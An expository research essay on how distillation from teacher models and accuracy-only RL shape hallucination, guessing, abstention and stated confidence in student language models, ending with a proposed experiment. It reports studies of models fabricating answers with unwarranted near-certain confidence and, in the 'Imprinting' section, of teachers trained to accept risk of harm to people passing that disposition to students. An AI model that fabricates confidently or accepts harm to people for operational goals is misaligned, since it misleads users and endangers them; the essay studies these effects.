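The two accounts differ about repeated guesses only when one guess is more likely to be right than the others. For an unknown birthday, every date is about equally likely, so accuracy-only grading doesn't favour giving the same date each time. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai are therefore consistent with both accounts.

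In the Nature experiment, Kalai and colleagues had frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This consistency check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the models' errors therefore varied between attempts, as the imitation account predicts, although some questions may have had no clear best guess.

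The same check reversed a ranking, much as in the illustration. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its average score, with a penalty of 1, from 0.43 to 0.52.

Repeated errors can have causes other than accuracy-only grading. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varied errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors did not. Tan and colleagues did not determine the cause, but suggested misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. A student that had learned a false belief from its teacher would also repeat it.

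The sampling method also affects how often the imitator gives each answer. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes probable words even more likely. At that temperature, the imitator would name town A 53% of the time instead of 40%.

Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Althoubi tested maths and multiple-choice questions, not recall of obscure facts, but researchers comparing distilled students would still need to keep the reasoning mode the same.

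On-policy distillation blurs the prediction further. SFT makes the student match the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities over the questions it can't tell apart. A common on-policy loss instead penalizes the student for choosing words the teacher finds unlikely. If the student can't tell the questions apart, this loss is lowest when

q(y) is proportional to exp(average of log p(y))

where p(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y and q(y) is the student's. This is a geometric average, which favours the most common answer. In the poets example, if the teacher gives each wrong town a probability of 0.1%, the student names town A 53% of the time. If the teacher gives each wrong town one chance in a million, the figure is 75%. An on-policy student can therefore come to repeat its best guess without any accuracy-only reward.

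### What later RL would do to each cure

For groups of eight responses, the formula from Bottman and Oblomkov gives a rough idea of how quickly RL would undo each cure in the illustration.

The honest teacher's student answers 60% of the questions it doesn't know. Accuracy-only grading pushes it towards answering with a strength of 7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.084. For a relabelled student that still answered 2% of such questions, the push would be only 0.007, about a twelfth as strong. The effect of relabelling should therefore last longer under accuracy-only RL than the effect of honest teaching, although training on other questions could still erode it.

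If the reward subtracts a point for each error, the push on the honest teacher's student is −1.5, strongly towards abstaining. The push on the guessing teacher's student is still zero, because that student never abstains. An honest teacher may therefore be useful even though its student still guesses, because the student also produces abstentions that RL can reinforce.

### Where the illustration is too simple

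The student might know things the teacher doesn't. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) has a separate category for problems on which the student succeeds more often than its stronger teacher. Suppose 40 of the 500 answers the student knows are among the 200 the teacher doesn't know. An honest teacher would then teach the student to withhold those 40 answers and to guess more often on the rest. The student would get 477 right and 323 wrong and abstain on 200, with fewer right answers and more errors than in the original example.

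An honest teacher can still be wrong. According to *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), on some tasks, more than half the time, teachers gave a higher probability to solutions with wrong answers than to correct ones. In on-policy distillation, such a teacher would steer its student towards the wrong answers.

Relabelling is less exact in practice too. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) compared targets based on a larger model's knowledge with targets based on the student's own. As in *R-Tuning*, they counted an answer as known if the model got it right. If the student gets one attempt per question, it will guess 25 of its 500 unknown answers correctly, and these will be counted as known. It will then learn to guess on 5% of the questions it doesn't know, which leaves about 24 errors instead of none. Asking each question several times would catch most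 of these lucky guesses.

The illustration also assumes that relabelling doesn't stop the student from giving answers it knows. But with the relabelling method in *Stick to What You Know*, the model also declined more answerable questions. The problem can be worse in small models. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports that students with up to 3.8 billion parameters that were trained with added refusals tended to choose any abstention option offered, even on four benchmarks where abstaining was never correct.

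The results also assume that the student samples responses in proportion to their probabilities. If it always gave its most probable complete response, the honest teacher's student would say "I don't know" to all 500 questions, because that reply has a probability of 40% and each answer only 3%. It would make no errors, just like the relabelled student. Real models choose one word at a time, so even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, the student could still guess if several answers began with the same word and made it more probable than the "I" in "I don't know". A study that used only greedy decoding might still miss much of the guessing that users would see with sampling.

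Finally, a student can express doubt without abstaining, for example by stating how confident it is. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Illusion of Certainty* for methods like that of Shenfeld and colleagues, where the teacher and student are the same model and differ only in that the teacher's prompt includes help, such as a correct solution. Because the teacher sees the solution, it can state a confidence close to 100%, and the student learns to do the same without seeing it.

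Their remedy is to relabel the confidence instead of the answer. The student attempts each question several times, and the share of correct attempts becomes its target confidence. For the 300 questions in the illustration that only the teacher can reliably answer, the target would be about 5%.

When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary on-policy distillation to train Qwen 3 8B on science questions, its average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. Its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed, although they blame distillation for severe overconfidence. With relabelled confidence, the model's stated confidence averaged 38%, about 12 points below its accuracy. These results are for single answers. For students that carry out long tasks as agents, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that whether calibration passes from teacher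 to student remains largely untested.

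## What has been observed in distilled students

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that students trained on the output of commercial assistants copied the assistants' style but gained little factual accuracy. Gao and Schulman had predicted that such students would sound confident without having the facts to support it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a student guesses or abstains when it lacks a fact, but most later studies of distilled students also report only accuracy. Abstention rates for a teacher and its student on the same questions are hard to find.

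A student's accuracy can rise while its reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a medical model trained on a stronger teacher's worked answers gave better final answers but made more errors in its individual steps. The researchers grouped the steps by function, such as ruling out an option or stating a medical fact, and found that errors became more common in every group, by 16 to 20 percentage points in several. The reasoning had more errors even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation.

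### Students of a reasoning model

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on worked answers from R1, its reasoning model. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares four of these students with the models they were trained from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after distillation. R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA and 79.0% on TriviaQA.

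| Student | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, and Yao and colleagues conclude that distillation alone makes models more prone to hallucination. But accuracy would also fall if the students abstained more often, and R1's students do abstain. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student hallucinated less after longer reasoning, it did so mostly by declining to answer.

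Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that never reached an answer. In 18% of the TriviaQA errors by a smaller, 7-billion-parameter R1 student, the reasoning kept returning to the same flawed idea. A model stuck in such a loop can reach its length limit before it answers. A missing answer lowers accuracy, but it isn't a falsehood stated as fact.

Another of their examples is closer to hallucination in that sense. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, the 32-billion-parameter student chose Freddie Keppard in its reasoning, with a note that it wasn't entirely confident, but gave Fred Hager as its final answer with no sign of doubt. Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, although Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer. Answers that contradicted the reasoning made up less than 2% of the smaller student's errors.

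The losses don't follow the pattern we would expect if the gap in knowledge between teacher and student caused them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen started with similar TriviaQA scores, about 15 points below R1, but Llama lost 16 points and Qwen lost 1. On SimpleQA, the largest loss was in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which started closest to R1. This evidence against the imitation account is weak, because a model that starts at 5% can lose at most 5 points and the students come from different families. Developers also train reasoning models mainly on problems such as maths and code, so R1's answers may have contained few facts that the students didn't know.

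Yao and colleagues came close to testing the prediction about repeated wrong answers. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and treated the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.112 to 0.127 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. For Qwen3-14B, a distilled model from another series, it rose from 0.110 to 0.183. But this measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it doesn't show whether the students' wrong answers became more repetitive. The students also reasoned before answering, which can make wrong answers more alike even without further training, as Althoubi found.

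*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that a model distilled from R1 fabricated more in tasks that involve software tools, and interprets this as a sign that distillation passes on a tendency to hallucinate. But turning on reasoning mode in Qwen 3 models also increased such fabrications, so the distilled model may have fabricated more because it reasoned at length, whether or not R1 had the same tendency.

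### Students of deliberately unhelpful teachers

*Distillation Traps and Guards* makes the most direct claim that students learn a habit of guessing from their teachers. It suggests that RL with right-or-wrong rewards makes a teacher overconfident, and that a student distilled from it then fabricates answers to knowledge questions. The researchers cite Kalai and colleagues on the role of RL, but they present that role as a hypothesis and did not test it.

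These students also had unusual teachers. The researchers wanted to help companies stop others from copying their models, so they trained Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 8B to give correct answers in text to which a much smaller model would assign low probability. The teachers learned to add distractions. For example, the Gemma teacher solved an arithmetic problem about selling eggs, then mentioned the Swahili word for eggs and the chemical symbol for gold. The researchers also trained versions of both teachers to be easier for a small model to follow. The table gives the students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

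| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 34.4% | 29.7% |
| On-policy distillation, original teacher | 39.2% | 45.7% |
| Teacher made easier to copy | 40.0% | 54.6% |
| Teacher made harder to copy | 27.5% | 12.3% |

Distillation from the original teachers raised the students' accuracy, so the collapse came from the deliberate changes to the teachers. The teachers that were easier to copy produced the best students, perhaps because their text suited a small model. But those teachers had also become more accurate, so the comparison can't show how much the better fit helped.

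To classify the failures, the researchers took questions that a student had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterwards. They read some of the responses, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find similar ones, and revised their categories as they went. They settled on three kinds of failure: fabricated answers, mostly to knowledge questions; correct answers that the student abandoned after needless checking; and repeated phrases or drift from the required format. They don't report how often each occurred.

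The students had already answered the selected questions correctly, so most of the failures are correct answers they lost, not attempts to state facts they had never learned. The researchers also didn't count abstentions or compare teachers with and without RL, so the study doesn't measure inherited overconfidence or gaps in knowledge, or separate one from the other.

The researchers did offer one sign of fabrication, a large gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts at a question was right and how often the majority vote was right. On MMLU-Pro, however, the damaged students' gap fell after distillation, from 37 to 26 points for Gemma and from 42 to 30 for Qwen. On SuperGPQA, another knowledge test, it was 33 or 34 points both before and after.

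Over sixteen attempts per question, the damaged students did worse than random guessing. They gave the right answer at least once on only 45% and 38% of MMLU-Pro questions, while independent random guesses among ten options would do so 81% of the time. Many of their attempts must have repeated a wrong option or failed to give a valid answer.

The evidence for the second kind of failure is stronger. The researchers took reasoning in which a student had reached the correct answer and then changed it, and gave the teachers only the part up to the correct answer. The teachers kept that answer 89–95% of the time.

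### A disposition that passes through correct answers

Training a student only on the correct answers of a teacher that guesses may not be enough to keep the student from learning to guess. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) gives a reason for this doubt, although its experiments were on attitudes to harm, not guessing.

Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen 3 32B to accept a risk of harm to people in 22 scenarios and another copy to avoid it. Both copies and the original model then answered science and other technical questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three models could answer correctly, and took one correct response from each model. They used these responses to train students from other model series, then tested the students in scenarios where an operational goal conflicts with human safety.

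Qwen 2.5 7B avoided the harmful option 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 28% and 52%. The teachers scored 25% and 56%, so the students picked up most of the difference without seeing any examples about harm. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and the choice of teacher didn't consistently change how often students refused harmful requests.

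Part of the signal lay in the roughly 2% of the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many of these were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training loss, the difference between the two students shrank from 28 to 20 points for Qwen and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink it. Having another model rewrite the responses didn't remove the difference.

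A willingness to guess might spread in the same way. If it did, a student could learn to guess even from the correct answers of a teacher that guesses. The calculation for distilled students would then underestimate the harm, because it counts only the guesses the student sees. Nobody appears to have tested this. The teachers in the experiment were deliberately trained to have their attitudes, and a habit that arises from accuracy-only RL may affect the text less.

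Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation. The students wrote their own responses to 6,943 knowledge questions, and the teachers only scored them. The students of the two teachers still differed, by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite. These gaps are much smaller than when the students copied the teachers' text, but the training questions and method were also different.

### When the student writes the text

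On-policy distillation changes which texts the student learns from, but the scores still depend on which facts the teacher has learned. Suppose a student that hasn't learned where a poet was born writes town C, and the teacher has learned that it was town A. At the town's name, the teacher gives C a low probability and A a high one. If the loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word, training pushes the student towards A, an answer it hasn't learned, as SFT does.

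Some versions of the method use only the teacher's score for the words the student actually wrote. The derivation in *Distillation Traps and Guards* shows that the update to any other word then doesn't depend on the probability the teacher assigns it. When the student writes a wrong word, it learns that the word was a poor choice but not which word was right.

In both versions, the teacher also scores the student's abstentions. If the student cannot answer a question that the teacher can and writes "I don't know", the teacher assigns that reply a low probability, and training discourages it.

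The geometric average that describes the common on-policy loss gives a rough idea of the net effect. In the illustration with 1,000 questions, the student doesn't know the answers to 500, and an honest teacher knows 60% of those. Each question has 20 plausible answers, so any one of them is the teacher's answer to 3% of these questions. If the teacher gives a probability of ε to every response except its own, then

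abstentions : answers = ε^0.6 : 20 × ε^0.97

This calculation treats each response as a single choice. If ε is one in a million, the student abstains on 89% of the questions it doesn't know the answer to and makes about 51 errors, compared with 285 under SFT. If ε is one in a thousand, it abstains on only 39% and makes about 290 errors. On-policy distillation can therefore prevent most of the errors caused by the knowledge gap or almost none of them, depending on how little probability the teacher assigns to other responses.

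An honest teacher that knew more would still cause more errors in the student. With ε at one in a million, if the teacher knew 900 answers instead of 800, the student's errors would rise from about 51 to about 326.

The main theoretical case for on-policy distillation concerns a different problem. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a teacher that departs from ideal behaviour with probability η at each step. They show that the number of texts a student needs in order to match the ideal teacher by copying fixed texts grows with

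(1 − η)^−(H + 2)

where H is the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a slip and 100 steps, the student needs roughly 190 times as many texts as it would from a teacher that never slips. With on-policy feedback, the requirement grows only with the square of H. In experiments with modular addition and grade-school maths, their version of on-policy distillation did much better than copying when the teacher was noisy.

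For a factual answer with five steps, the same formula gives a factor of only 1.4, so copying loses little. The theory also assumes that the student can behave exactly like the ideal teacher. A student that lacks the teacher's facts cannot, so the result does not apply to the knowledge gap.

There is more evidence about the stated confidence of on-policy students than about their abstention. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on two kinds of task with two versions of the method. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight combinations, including those with Qwen 3 8B on science questions, though sometimes only slightly.

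Stated confidence could still become less useful. On tool-use tasks, Qwen 3 8B gave a correct response higher confidence than a wrong one in 40% of pairs before distillation but only 9% afterwards, because its stated confidence was then almost always close to 100%. A developer couldn't have used it to decide which answers to withhold. With targets based on the student's own success rate, the share rose to 56%. Under one version of ordinary on-policy distillation, Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all reported nearly the same high confidence, although the larger ones were more accurate. This fits the idea that the students had copied the confidence of a better-informed teacher.

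*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes an on-policy method for long factual answers. A small model assesses how reliable its information is and then answers, while a stronger teacher scores the whole text word by word. Whether this solves the problem depends on whether the teacher's scores reflect its own knowledge or the student's. If the student guesses a birthplace correctly and labels it reliable, a teacher with that knowledge may score both the birthplace and the label highly, even though the student was guessing.

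*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* defines a measure for this kind of mismatch, the calibration-transfer gap, which is the largest error that a confidence estimator tuned on the teacher can make when applied to the student. Such an estimator will tend to be overconfident in situations that the teacher could handle but the student can't.

### Crossing teacher abstention with relabelling

Three of the predictions about distilled students have not been tested directly: that a more knowledgeable honest teacher causes more errors, that an honest teacher's student guesses less than a guessing teacher's, and that the two accounts lead to different patterns of repeated errors. The closest evidence for the first comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that a model wrote less accurate biographies after training on text it had written with the help of retrieved documents. However, they measured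 whether claims were supported, not how often the model abstained.

A single experiment could test all three. Researchers would first train two teachers from the same model with RL, grading one only on accuracy and penalizing the other for errors. Both teachers should answer roughly the same questions correctly when told to make their best guess. Otherwise, they would differ in knowledge as well as in honesty.

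The researchers would then ask the student each training question several times to find out what it knows. Each teacher's answers would form one training set. A second set from each teacher would keep the teacher's wording where the student knows the answer and use "I don't know" everywhere else. If the student knows something the teacher doesn't, the relabelled set should contain the correct answer. The researchers would then use SFT to train a separate copy of the student on each of the four sets.

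| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Honest teacher's own targets against the same teacher's relabelled targets | Errors from the knowledge gap |
| Guessing teacher's own targets against the honest teacher's own targets | Errors from the teacher's guessing |
| The two relabelled sets against each other | A habit of guessing carried by wording alone |

The third comparison matters because of the *Imprinting* results. The two relabelled sets would contain the same answers and abstentions and differ only in the teachers' phrasing and reasoning. If the guessing teacher's student still guessed more often than the other student, relabelling would not fully solve the problem.

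The test questions should be about people and places that don't appear in the training data. The researchers should test the student before and after training, and count correct answers, errors and abstentions separately for facts it originally knew and facts it didn't. This would distinguish correct answers the student lost from guesses it started making. The researchers should also sample each question many times with reasoning switched off and record how often two wrong answers to the same question match.

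Researchers could add a training set with as many abstentions as the relabelled sets but attach them to random questions, as Kang and colleagues did, to show whether matching abstentions to the student's knowledge matters. They could vary the teacher's knowledge without changing the model by giving the honest teacher reference documents for some of the questions it can't answer. They could also repeat the four main conditions with on-policy distillation, although the teacher would then need to score each response according to what the student knows.

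In the illustration, the four main students would make 285, 475, 0 and 0 errors on a test of 1,000 questions. The sampling error on each count would be about 15, so effects of that size would be easy to see. Detecting smaller effects would require several training runs. A final round of accuracy-only RL on all four students would show whether guessing returns, and whether it returns more slowly after relabelling, as the formula from Bottman and Oblomkov suggests.
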